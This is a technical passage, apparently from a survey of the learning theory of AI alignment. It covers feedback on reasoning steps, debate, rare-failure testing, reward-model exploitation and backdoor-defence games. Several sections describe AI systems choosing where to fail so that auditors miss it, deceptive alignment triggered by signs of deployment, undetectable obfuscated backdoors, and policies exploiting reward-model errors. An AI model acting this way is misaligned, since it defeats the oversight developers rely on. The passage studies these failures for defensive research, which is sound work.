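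The same paper describes a class of next-token rules that can run any program with S states for T steps. Given the full chain of thought, a learner can find such a rule in time polynomial in T, from a number of examples that depends mainly on S. So if feedback showed every step of a compact policy's computation, an efficient learner could find the policy, even if it contained a cipher. AES, for example, begins by combining the prompt with the key, bit by bit, using "exclusive or". Anyone who sees the prompt and the result of that step can recover a 128-bit key from a single example by applying "exclusive or" again, whereas no feasible number of final answers would reveal the key.

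### A parity as running sums

Detailed feedback makes a parity over a hidden subset of bits much easier to learn. Suppose there are five input bits, and the hidden subset is the first, second and fourth. The teacher adds these bits one at a time and writes down after each whether the sum so far is odd (1) or even (0). For the input 10110, the teacher writes 1, 1, 0. Starting from 0, the parity changed, stayed the same and changed again, so the added bits were 1, 0 and 1. The first added bit could be the first, third or fourth input bit, since all three equal 1. For the input 01100, the teacher writes 0, 1, 1, so the first added bit was 0, which rules out the third input bit. On average, each random example halves the number of wrong candidates for each step.

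If the hidden subset contains 50 of the 100 input bits, 20 examples are enough to determine it with probability above 99.5%. The learner only has to count how often each input bit matches each change in the sum. These counts are averages, so the statistical query bound on parities no longer applies.

The method also tolerates noise. Suppose the teacher gets each addition wrong 27% of the time and carries the mistakes forward. After 50 steps, the final answers match the true parity half the time, to within one part in 10^16, so they are useless on their own. But each change in the running sum still matches the right input bit 73% of the time and any other bit 50% of the time. By a standard bound, about 500 examples are enough to find the whole subset with 99% confidence.

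### When teachers explain differently

These results assume that all the steps come from one rule, but real data sets combine explanations from many sources. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where every teacher is correct and reaches the same final answers, but by different steps. It proves two negative results and a positive one.

A second teacher is enough to restore the hardness of learning repeated linear thresholds, even if the learner knows which teacher explained each example. Suppose a request is acceptable if some score falls in one of several permitted ranges. Alice checks the forbidden ranges one by one and notes whether the score lies outside each. Bob checks the permitted ranges and notes whether the score lies inside each. Both methods are valid, and either teacher would reveal where the ranges lie by explaining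 every request. But suppose Alice explains only the acceptable requests and Bob only the unacceptable ones. Alice's notes then always read "outside, outside, outside", and Bob's always read "not inside, not inside". The learner could have written these notes from the verdicts alone, so they add no information. The proof applies this idea to the decryption function of a lattice-based cipher, which has both kinds of explanation, and shows that a learner that succeeded would break the cipher.

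One version of this theorem assumes that no quantum algorithm can solve certain lattice problems in time 2^o(N), where N is the dimension of the lattice. It applies when the number of steps is allowed to grow slightly faster than log d · log log d. The other version assumes that local pseudorandom generators exist and applies if the number of steps grows at all. In both, the hardness depends on a hidden pattern in which teacher explains which prompt. If the learner could predict which teacher would explain a new prompt, it could fit a separate rule to each teacher's examples and use the right one.

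The second theorem removes that pattern. A randomly chosen teacher explains each example, but the learner doesn't know which teacher. Suppose each acceptable request's score falls in exactly one permitted range, and each teacher goes through the ranges in a different order. The notes for an acceptable request contain a single "inside" at a random position, and those for an unacceptable request contain none. Again, the learner could have produced such notes from the verdicts alone. Under the same assumptions, no polynomial-time learner succeeds if the numbers of teachers and steps both grow slowly with d. Joshi and colleagues conjecture that two teachers would be enough to make learning hard here too.

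In this second case, a modest set of examples is enough for efficient learning if they are filtered to include only those from one known teacher. Without filtering, no polynomial number of examples is enough.

The third theorem lets the learner decide which examples get an explanation. It starts with a large sample of final answers and then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a small batch of examples, favouring those that earlier rules got wrong.
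2. Ask for the steps on the whole batch from a single teacher, who may be a different one each time.
3. Fit a rule to those steps, and try another batch if the rule's weighted error on the full sample exceeds 25%.
4. Give more weight to the examples that the new rule got wrong.

The final policy takes a weighted vote among the rules. This is boosting, a standard way to combine weak predictors into a strong one. The learner runs in polynomial time whenever it can efficiently fit a rule to one teacher's steps. With a million final answers, it needs at most 117 rounds, and at most 15 batches per round for 99% confidence in the result. The size of a batch doesn't depend on the target accuracy, so no single teacher has to explain much. Each teacher has to explain everything in the batch, so they can't stick to examples on which their explanations are empty.

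Learning can still be efficient when explanations differ. In the parity task with 50 relevant bits, a teacher can add the bits in any of about 3 × 10^64 orders. Joshi and colleagues prove that a simple learner finds the relevant bits efficiently even if an adversary picks the order separately for each example. They also trained small transformers on parities of 50, 75 and 90 bits out of 100. The networks reached 100% accuracy whether the order was fixed or chosen randomly for each example. With a fixed order, the number of examples they needed barely depended on the number of relevant bits, while with random orders it grew roughly in proportion to that number.

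Nobody has tested these theorems on human annotators, so the following recommendations are inferences. A developer who pools explanations should record who wrote each one and have every annotator explain a random share of the prompts. Dividing the work by topic is probably harmless, since a learner can usually recognise the topic. Having one team explain only refusals and another only approvals would be riskier, particularly if their explanations follow a template such as "no permitted purpose applies". An explanation that names the rule a request breaks would carry more information than that template.

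### Scoring steps and scoring outcomes

So far the teacher has shown the learner the right steps. Feedback can also be a score for the learner's own work, given either for each step (process supervision) or only for the final result (outcome supervision). Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that outcome supervision needs at most polynomially more data than process supervision.

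The learner has records of past attempts, each with H steps and a total score. It looks for a scoring function whose step scores add up to the recorded totals as closely as possible, and then trains on those step scores as if a person had given them. To estimate a policy's average score to within ε, the number of attempts it needs is of order

H³ · C · log( |R| / δ ) / ε²,

where R is the class of candidate scoring functions. C is the largest ratio between how often the new policy and the old one reach a given situation and take a given action there. Comparing whole attempts would often give a far larger ratio.

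This advantage may not apply to language models. If a "situation" means all the text so far, every complete reply ends in a unique situation, so the two ratios are equal. C is small only if many different attempts pass through the same situations, as they do in a board game.

The theorem is compatible with the computational gap Joshi, Vardi and colleagues found, because it concerns the number of attempts, not running time. If R contains one scoring function for each key of a cipher, a modest number of attempts provides enough information to identify the right function, but computing which one it is still requires finding the key. The theorem also compares two ways of scoring steps the learner can already see, whereas the thresholds become easy to learn when the learner sees steps that would otherwise be hidden.

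Jia and colleagues also show how to derive step scores from outcomes. A step's advantage is how much it raises a policy's expected final score. A developer can estimate it by having the policy finish the task many times from that point. They prove that the advantage under any policy is a valid process reward. This helps if some early steps measurably raise the chance of success. On a hidden parity, a policy that guesses is right half the time whatever it has written before the last step, so every intermediate step has an advantage of zero and the derived scores add no information beyond the outcome.

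### Revealing part of a solution

A teacher can also show the beginning of a solution and leave the rest to the learner. If a task has n steps and the learner gets each right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^n. If the teacher reveals everything but the last step, the learner succeeds with probability p. Once the learner has mastered that step, the teacher can hide the one before it, and so on back to the first. The learner then does n short searches instead of one search among exponentially many solutions.

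*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a task called chain-of-parities. The model reads 16 bits and writes 16 pairs of bits. It can choose the first bit of each pair freely, but the second must be the parity of that first bit, the matching input bit and the second bit of the previous pair. A random answer in the right format has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being correct.

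AdaBack is a training method that shows a model less of an example's solution when the model does well on that example and more when it does badly. With AdaBack, a Llama model with a billion parameters, trained on 1,024 examples, learned the task in under 700 iterations. Supervised training on full solutions followed by reinforcement learning never got beyond a reward of 0.1, which the model earned just for using the right format. An older method that reveals parts of solutions without adapting to the model's progress reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

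Supervised training failed even with access to every step. Amani and colleagues attribute this to each step itself being a parity of three bits, which gradient descent can't learn from so few examples. Seeing the steps therefore helps only if the learner can learn each one from the data it has.

AdaBack also improved on standard reinforcement learning in three tests of school and competition mathematics. It gave no benefit to models already trained to follow instructions or to models that had seen most of the problem types in pretraining. It needs written solutions to start from, so it can't help where nobody can supply them.

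### Debate as a way to strengthen the judge

In all these methods, someone has to know the right answer or recognise it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person with less knowledge or time decides which is right. Training then rewards the winner. If honest arguments win, people can give accurate feedback on work they couldn't judge by themselves.

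The judge in a debate may have to check very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits a judge has to read to reach the right decision in *Debate is efficient with your time*. In cross-examination, one debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the other, Bob, points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads where Bob is pointing and checks that step. For a computation with m elementary operations, the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits, which is 43 bits for a trillion operations.

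Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems a debate judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the input, are exactly those in the class PSPACE/poly. A computer can solve these problems with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time, if it also gets a hint of polynomial length that depends only on n. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, because some of these problems seem to need exponential time. If Alice can run a computation herself, Bob can find a mistake by repeating it, so neither debater needs unlimited computing power.

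If feedback is the tighter limit, debate addresses it by letting a limited judge give the feedback that a stronger one would. Training still has to find debaters that can make the honest case. The judge's systematic mistakes also remain a problem, since a debater could steer the argument towards a step that people tend to misjudge.

### An estimator that exists but may be hard to find

A dishonest debater with ordinary computing power can exploit the fact that knowing a mistake exists is easier than finding it. Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A fast test tells both debaters that the number isn't prime, so Bob knows that one of Alice's claims is false. To show which one, he would have to factor the number, and nobody has published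 a fast method for doing that. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has come up in experiments with human debaters.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, divides her argument into claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. If one claim in ten is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she obscures the next round in the same way, his error falls to about 0.01. Alice earns points only for errors she can identify in Bob's estimates,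 so hiding a mistake gains her very little.

An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of her claims have a limited effect on the conclusion. If each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion can be wrong with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do, then ρ = 4. In a proof that needs all 100 steps to be right, ρ = 100. Alice's guaranteed reward shrinks as a power of 1/ρ, so she does badly with long chains of reasoning that have no redundancy. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. A July 2026 revision corrected this.

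The safety guarantee holds without stability. For any strategy Alice uses, there is an estimator that keeps her from gaining much by lying. If q is small, this estimator isn't much larger than Alice. Its size grows in proportion to q·2^(3q), which is about 1,500 for three claims and 10 billion for ten.

But the proof gives no practical way to build this estimator. Its procedure starts with an estimator that assigns equal probability to every combination of answers, finds a test by which Alice could tell its estimates from the truth, and adjusts the estimator to remove the difference. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test is left. Each adjustment requires the true answers, which take an exponential amount of computation to find, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that the procedure "cannot be run". The finished estimator is small because it stores only the results of these adjustments.

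Like the aligned policies discussed so far, a good estimator exists and is compact, but may be hard to find. The research agenda in the UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* suggests that the exponential-time procedure in the earlier version of the proof is "likely necessary". It calls for a proof or counterexample, and for natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time version would work. Ordinary training might still find a good estimator, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. If training produced a weak one, a dishonest prover could earn high rewards.

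### People who can't explain their judgements

The main objection to relying on visible steps is that people often don't know how they reach their judgements. In an example Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. If annotators explain their verdicts in this way, their explanations don't record the computation that produced those verdicts.

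The theorems don't require such a record, though. Any steps will do if a learner can imitate them and they lead to the right verdict. An explanation that someone makes up afterwards is just as good, as long as it would reliably produce the same verdicts on new cases. A developer can test this by training a model on the explanations and checking whether the steps it writes lead to the verdicts people give on new prompts. The objection is strongest where people give the same reasons for opposite verdicts.

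Explanations can also leave out some steps and still make learning practical, but the computation needed rises steeply with the size of the gaps. In the parity example, suppose the teacher writes down the running sum only after every fifth relevant bit. The learner then has to find five bits at once, which means testing about 75 million combinations for the first group. A computer can do this easily. If the teacher writes the sum down only after every tenth relevant bit, there are about 17 trillion combinations. No general theory yet covers missing steps, and Joshi, Magen and colleagues list them as an open problem.

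Judgements that people make in a second or two can still be hard to learn from final answers alone, even if that is too little time for a long hidden computation. Constant-depth threshold circuits finish in a few steps because they do most of their work in parallel, yet under standard assumptions they are hard to learn from their final answers.

When people can't explain a judgement at all, a developer can still use methods that need only verdicts. Membership queries are one example, since a person who can't say why a reply is wrong can often say whether it would still be wrong without a particular sentence. Another is debate, in which a person judges one small claim at a time. But debate needs a way to break the question into parts that people can judge, and there may not be one when a verdict rests on an overall impression.

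## Whether a low average error is enough

Good coverage and detailed feedback can make an aligned policy feasible to find, but "aligned" here allows the policy to fail on a fraction ε of inputs. The PAC guarantee doesn't limit how much damage those failures do, and it no longer holds if the inputs in deployment follow a different distribution from those in training.

### Why an average can mislead

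Suppose a policy fails on 0.1% of training prompts. If no prompt is more than 50 times as common in use as in training, the policy fails on at most 5% of prompts in use. But if users send prompts that had no chance of appearing in training, the training error doesn't measure how the policy handles them.

An agent can also cause such a shift through its own actions. Suppose it takes 100 steps and makes a mistake on 1% of steps that start from familiar situations. If every mistake leaves it in a familiar situation, it makes one mistake on average. If the first mistake leaves it in a situation so unfamiliar that it gets every later step wrong, it gets about 37 of the 100 steps wrong on average. Developers can reduce this effect by continuing to train the policy on the situations it actually reaches. But according to UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, such online training only bounds average regret,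 so single errors can still occur, and in some settings one error could cause large-scale harm.

Both examples assume that failures happen by accident. UK AISI notes in its alignment agenda that learning theory usually treats the ε failures as randomly spread over the inputs, whereas a sufficiently advanced system could choose where to fail. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a year, 100 of them critical, and its error rate must be at most 0.1%. If it makes 1,000 mistakes at random, there is about a 10% chance that any of them affects a critical decision. If it fails on all 100 critical decisions and no others, its error rate is only 0.01%, and an auditor who checks 1,000 random decisions has about a 90% chance of finding no mistakes.

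A developer who knows which decisions are critical can test them separately. This is the purpose of the hazard requirements in Aligned-PAC and of Nayebi's advice to concentrate oversight on the most dangerous states. Separate testing doesn't help if the system recognises critical decisions better than the developer does.

### How many tests a rare failure takes

As in the bound for clean examples, a policy that fails with probability ε or more on each independent trial passes n trials in a row with probability at most e^(−εn). For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below ε, this has to be no more than 0.05, so

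n ≥ ln(20) / ε ≈ 3/ε.

Showing that a failure rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million, and below one in a billion takes about three billion. At a minute per trial, people would need about 25,000 working years to judge three billion trials. If there is a single failure, the developer needs about 4.7 billion trials in total for the same confidence.

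The number of training examples needed grows at the same rate. By the same bound, the one-kilobyte policy that needed 555,000 examples at ε = 0.01 needs about 5.5 trillion at ε = 10^−9. The learner still counts as efficient, but no annotation project could supply that many examples.

Testing takes far fewer trials when the developer knows which kinds of requests are dangerous. Suppose that only requests about a power grid can lead to disaster, and that they make up one request in 100,000. An overall disaster rate of 10^−9 then corresponds to a rate of 10^−4 among those requests, which takes only 30,000 trials to check. But the developer has to have identified every dangerous category and be able to produce realistic requests from each one.

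Adding a monitor that checks the policy's actions can similarly reduce the testing needed, but only if the monitor can be tested without relying on the policy's real mistakes. If the policy makes a mistake in one case in 10,000 and the monitor misses one mistake in 100,000, the combined failure rate is 10^−9. Confirming the monitor's miss rate takes about 300,000 real mistakes, and the policy has to handle three billion cases to produce them. A developer can use artificial mistakes instead, but then has to assume that the monitor catches real ones just as often.

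### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that machine learning cannot produce AI that is both safe and highly capable. The paper says society will demand an error rate of at most 10^−9 from high-impact systems, and offers five "pillars of impossibility" to argue that no system meeting that standard can be found or checked.

To illustrate the requirement, Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second with an error rate of 10^−9 would fail catastrophically every 11.6 days. This calculation treats every error as catastrophic. If only one error in a million were, the same system would run for about 32,000 years between catastrophes. The strict limit should apply to catastrophic failures, and the limit on ordinary errors can be looser, as long as the system isn't choosing where to fail.

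In the argument's geometric pillar, Yao treats a network's weights as a point in a space with one dimension for each weight. Yao claims that the safe policies have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume in this space. Yao concludes that training will almost surely never reach a safe policy, and that random sampling would need around 2^1,000,000 attempts for a network with a million weights.

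Even if the safe policies did have measure zero, this wouldn't make them hard to learn, because measure reflects the chance of picking one at random, and learners don't pick policies at random. Consider rules that answer a request if a weighted sum of its 1,000 numerical attributes is positive. The rules that match a given one exactly have measure zero, because their weights must all be positive multiples of the same set of weights. If the attributes follow a bell curve, even the rules that disagree with it on less than 1% of requests make up only about one in 10^1,500. Yet linear programming finds such a rule in polynomial time from on the order of 100,000 labelled examples, and with more examples it can get arbitrarily close to the exact rule.

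The proof that safe policies have measure zero also contains an error. Yao counts a network as safe if its inputs' distance from the boundary where its decision changes, called the margin, meets a required minimum. Yao claims that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can always push the margin below this minimum. That can happen when the margin only just meets the minimum. But if the minimum is 0.1 and a network has a margin of 0.3, all sufficiently small changes to the weights leave the margin above 0.1, because it varies continuously with the weights. The safe networks therefore include a small ball around this one, which has positive volume, so their measure is not zero. Yao's lower bound on the risk of any learned policy also fails, because it assumes that safe policies have measure zero.

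An experiment in the same paper also suggests that good policies can make up a measurable share of the policy space. Yao sampled 50,000 linear policies at random, and 0.372% had a hazard probability below 1%. At that rate, it would take about 270 random draws on average to find one.

The verification pillar rests on a sound theorem that covers only very small error tolerances. Yao turns a logical formula with m variables into a policy that acts safely on an m-bit input exactly when the formula is true for that input. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is always true, and checking this is coNP-complete, so there is probably no fast general method. But if the formula is not always true, the policy may fail on as few as one of its 2^m inputs, so the theorem only covers error tolerances below 2^−m.

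The theorem does not apply to a tolerance of 10^−9 once inputs reach 30 bits, because 2^−m is then below the tolerance. Real prompts are far longer than 30 bits, so this result is the opposite of Yao's claim that the tolerance falls in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. With 29 bits or fewer the theorem does apply, but there are at most 537 million possible inputs, and a computer could test them all. For longer inputs, three billion random trials are enough to check the tolerance statistically, however complex the policy is.

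Exact questions about a network can be even harder to answer. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete to decide whether some patch of fixed pixel values forces an image classifier to give a chosen answer whatever the rest of the image shows. This puts the task among the hardest problems of deciding whether some choice works against every possible response. The result also concerns the worst case, because a patch that works on 99.9% of images wouldn't count.

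Yao's statistical argument is stronger. Learning from experience about a disaster that occurs with probability p takes more than 1/p samples, which matches the number needed to test for it. Yao answers the objection that worst cases may be rare in practice by saying that a capable optimiser will search for edge cases instead of encountering them at random. UK AISI has the same worry about systems that choose where to fail, and this worry doesn't depend on any of the five proofs.

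### An accurate reward model with a bad optimal policy

Ordinary optimisation against a learned reward model can produce a policy that finds edge cases, even if the policy has no hidden intentions. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) shows this and calls the problem error-regret mismatch, in which the reward model is accurate on its training data but the policy that maximises its scores is bad.

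Let r(x, y) be the true score of a reply, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and r̂(x, y) the reward model's estimate. Let D now be the distribution of prompt-reply pairs used to train the reward model. The reward model is accurate to within ε if

E[ | r̂(x, y) − r(x, y) | ] ≤ ε, where (x, y) comes from D.

A policy's regret is 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if it is the worst. Fluri and colleagues call a data distribution D safe, for a given ε and a regret limit L, if every reward model whose average error on D is at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L. They prove that D is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and D gives a total probability below ε to everything that policy does.

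For example, suppose there is one dangerous request with three possible replies. A refusal scores 1, while a plain harmful answer and a harmful answer in an unusual style both score 0. The training data contains these replies in proportions of 60%, 39.5% and 0.5%. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the third a score of 1.1. Its average error is 0.005 × 1.1 = 0.0055, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. But the policy with the highest predicted score always gives the harmful answer in the unusual style, so it has the worst possible regret.

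The data would be safe here if the average error had to be below 0.5%. To rank the unusual answer level with the refusal, the reward model's errors on the two must add up to at least 1, and putting the whole error on the rarer reply contributes 0.005 to the average. More generally, Fluri and colleagues prove that any D that gives every pair some probability is safe for a small enough ε. For a single choice among replies, their bound comes to

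ε < min D · L / √2,

where min D is the probability of the rarest reply. With a million possible replies, the rarest has a probability of at most 10^−6. For L = 0.5, the bound would then require an average error below about 4 × 10^−7.

No choice of training data avoids the problem if there are enough different ways to behave badly. If at least 1/ε policies each have high regret and no two of them share any behaviour, then at least one of them has probability ε or less under the training distribution D. At ε = 1%, a hundred separate styles of harmful answer are enough. Fluri and colleagues give the examples of answering in different languages or replacing every space with a cat emoji.

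They prove a similar result for training on comparisons with a penalty for drifting from the base model. It applies if every prompt has some bad reply that the base model is sufficiently unlikely to give. Even a rare reply can overcome the penalty if its score is moderately inflated. If the base model gives a bad reply with probability one in a million and the penalty weight β is 0.1, a predicted score 1.84 points above the alternatives makes the trained policy give that reply 99% of the time. About two in a million of the pairs drawn from the base model would contain the reply, so the error would barely affect the reward model's accuracy on its training data.

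Therefore, even if the base model has good coverage, the training data must also cover the bad replies to guarantee that optimisation won't exploit the reward model.

The theorems show that a harmful reward model can fit the data, but they don't estimate how likely training is to produce one. Fluri and colleagues describe their results as weak evidence that current techniques aren't ready for high-stakes use. A developer can also collect ratings on the new policy's own replies. In the example, those replies would all be harmful answers in the unusual style, so the error would be obvious immediately. If there are a hundred such styles, finding them all may take a hundred rounds of this. Failures in training do little harm, because the developer can discard the replies. UK AISI therefore asks whether a deployed system could use similar methods on candidate actions before it carries one out.

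### A game for detecting the trigger

Another way to deal with rare failures is to accept that the policy has some and recognise the inputs that cause them as they arrive. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when this is possible. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. The paper uses backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a system cooperates when it detects signs of training and stops when they are missing.

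The defender gets to see a particular input for a good reason. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues used digital signatures to build backdoors that no efficient defender can detect by examining the model alone. Christiano and colleagues therefore define a game with a class F of yes-or-no functions, in which the defender has to judge one input:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
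2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from F that differs from f on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description and knows how it labels random inputs from the attacker's distribution. The class F is defendable if the defender can win with high probability.

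The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, they would take two functions that differ on one input and use either one as the original. The defender could then only guess whether a given function was the original or the backdoored one.

### Why rarity helps this defender

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the result depends almost entirely on the VC dimension d of the class. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and that no defender can win with probability above 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, or above one half where that bound is lower, since guessing always wins half the time. Success is nearly certain exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d. With d = 1,000, the best defender wins at least 98.5% of the time if ε = 10^−6, but at most 50.05% of the time if ε = 10^−3.

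The defender's winning strategy is to learn the function again. It labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the function it received, fits a new function to them, and checks whether the two functions agree on the suspicious input. At ε = 10^−6, the sample contains 200,000 inputs, which is enough to predict a function with d = 1,000 with an error of at most 0.5%. At least 80% of samples this size contain no input on which f and f* differ. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises the alarm if most of the new functions disagree with the one it received on the suspicious input.

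The strategy fails when ε is large because the attacker can use a set of d inputs that F shatters. The attacker gives these inputs random labels and reverses the label of the trigger. Since the labels were already random, the altered function looks just like an unaltered one.

Rare failures take many tests to find, but they make this kind of defence more reliable. At ε = 10^−9 and d = 1,000, the defender wins more than 99.99% of the time. The defender needs about 200 million labels for each new function, but the suspect function supplies them, so no person has to label anything.

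The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* argues that deceptive behaviour would often fall in the defendable range. A network's VC dimension is roughly comparable to its number of weights. If developers use about as many training examples as weights, training would catch and correct a deceptive model that differed from a good one more than about once in that many examples.

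However, ARC doubts that the relearning strategy would work against deceptive alignment. The strategy works in the game because random samples are unlikely to include a random trigger, but a deceptive system would choose its trigger by reasoning about its situation. Training new models in the same way might also produce the same deception, so they could all agree with the old one. Christiano and colleagues also suggest picking a function at random from those close to the suspect one, which works almost as well in the game. This needs only one draw and may not require learning from scratch, but deception could survive if many of the nearby functions share it.

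### Fast defence and obfuscation

The general strategy takes exponential time because its predictor has to search an enormous graph. If F is efficiently PAC learnable, the defender can use the efficient learner instead. The rest of the argument stays the same, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, provided ε is below some polynomial limit.

Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defence is impossible for polynomial-size circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient program that rewrites any circuit so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two circuits with identical behaviour it started from. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to build one from well-studied assumptions.

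The attacker starts with an obfuscated pseudorandom function. After learning the trigger, the attacker "punctures" the key, which produces a new key that works on every input except the trigger and reveals nothing useful about the function's value there. The attacker then writes the wrong value for the trigger into the circuit and obfuscates the result. The new function differs from the original on one of 2^n inputs.

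We can see why the defender can't tell the original and backdoored circuits apart by comparing each with a third circuit, which uses the punctured key but stores the correct bit for the trigger. The third circuit behaves exactly like the original, so obfuscation hides the difference between those two. It differs from the backdoored circuit only in the stored bit. Someone who has only the punctured key can't tell the correct bit from a random one, and so can't tell it from the wrong bit either. An efficient defender therefore does almost no better than guessing.

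Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a precise construction, though ARC points out that trained networks are already hard for people to understand. A developer can also record the whole training process, which gives it information that this defender lacks. Anyone who knew the attacker's original key, for example, could easily detect the trigger.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) supports this hope for attackers who can only tamper with training labels. Such an attacker never chooses the function directly. The paper shows that any trigger rule they can install this way is efficiently learnable, so the obfuscation barrier doesn't apply. An attacker who can edit the weights can still use rules that nobody can efficiently recover.

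### Defence without learning

Decision trees show that a defender can sometimes do better than relearning the function. A decision tree checks one attribute at a time and gives its answer at an endpoint called a leaf. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and its attributes are uniformly random bits. The defender follows the suspicious input to its leaf, counts the different attributes the tree checked on the way, and raises the alarm if there are 17 or more.

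This works because a random input rarely reaches such a deep leaf. A leaf that depends on 17 attributes receives one input in 131,072, so all the leaves at least that deep together receive less than 1% of inputs. But the attacker's trigger has to reach one of these deep leaves in either the original tree or the altered one. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees, so if both leaves were shallow, the trees would disagree on too many inputs. When ε is below 10^−10, the defender is right at least 99% of the time.

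The check takes no more time than running the tree once and needs no examples. By contrast, Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient method for learning polynomial-size trees from uniformly random examples, although one exists if the learner can choose the inputs. They call this kind of defence mechanistic because it examines how the function reached its answer. They think it is more likely than relearning to detect deceptive alignment, since it might reveal the mechanism by which a system concludes that it is no longer in training.

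The tree example doesn't quite separate defence from learning. A defender who holds the tree can query it on any input, so the known learning method would also give an efficient, though slower, defence. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) make a similar point in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* about noisy parities, which become easy to learn with queries. In the game they study, the defender tries to repair the model's answers instead of detecting the trigger.

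Christiano and colleagues describe an artificial class of functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. The functions are random, and any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a second function close enough to the first. They rely on an idealised source of randomness that every program can consult. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace this source if one-way functions exist, and UK AISI lists this among its open problems. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have proved the conjecture or found a natural class with the same property.

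Their main candidate for a natural class is polynomial-size Boolean formulae, which Kearns and Valiant showed are hard to learn under cryptographic assumptions. Thomas Read found a counterexample to defending formulae the way one defends trees, by raising the alarm when an input produces an unusual combination of values somewhere in the formula. His original formula accepts an input if its last two bits are both 1, and the altered one also accepts a single additional input, the trigger. Read wrote the altered formula so that, on random inputs, every combination of values appears at every gate with probability at least 1/8, so the trigger doesn't look unusual at any single gate. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form exposes the trigger, but nobody has turned this into an efficient defence for all formulae.

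## What the training of current language models shows

Training seems to work fairly well for current language models. Even *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most of them as "pretty well aligned". But it is hard to tell from this whether the search for an aligned policy is feasible in general. Models also misbehave for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the search.

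### Three causes of a misaligned result

Training can produce a misaligned policy because the optimiser fails to find a policy that fits the feedback, because the policy learns wrong behaviour that the feedback rewarded, or because the policy behaves well on prompts like those in training but badly on others. Only the first is direct evidence that the search is hard.

Three measurements can separate these causes. Let a be the rate at which the source of the feedback (annotators, a reward model or an automatic checker) rejects the policy's replies to fresh prompts of the kind used in training. Let b be the rate at which the intended standard rejects the same replies, and c the rate at which it rejects the policy's replies in actual use. Then

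c = a + (b − a) + (c − b).

Suppose a is 2%, b is 5% and c is 20%. Then 2 of the 20 points come from failure to fit the feedback, a net 3 from mistaken feedback, and 15 from poor generalisation.

The prompts used to measure a have to be new because a large network can memorise its training examples. A network trained on 10,000 labels from the cipher standard might fit all of them and still be right only half the time on new prompts. Someone who checked only the training examples would see a perfect fit and wrongly blame generalisation instead of the search.

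Even a high value of a is weak evidence of hardness. The network may be too small, the data may be too scarce, or the annotators may contradict each other so often that no policy could satisfy them. A researcher can attribute a high value to the search only if they know that a better policy exists. The usual way to show this is to train one, which also shows that the search was feasible. A researcher can avoid this problem by generating the feedback from a known rule and checking whether training recovers it, as in the experiments with parities. None of the studies below does this for judgements about conduct, so they can show that a behaviour was feasible to learn, but not that one was infeasible.

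### Ten failures that AI agents reduced

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how far training could reduce ten known failures in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief), and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants).

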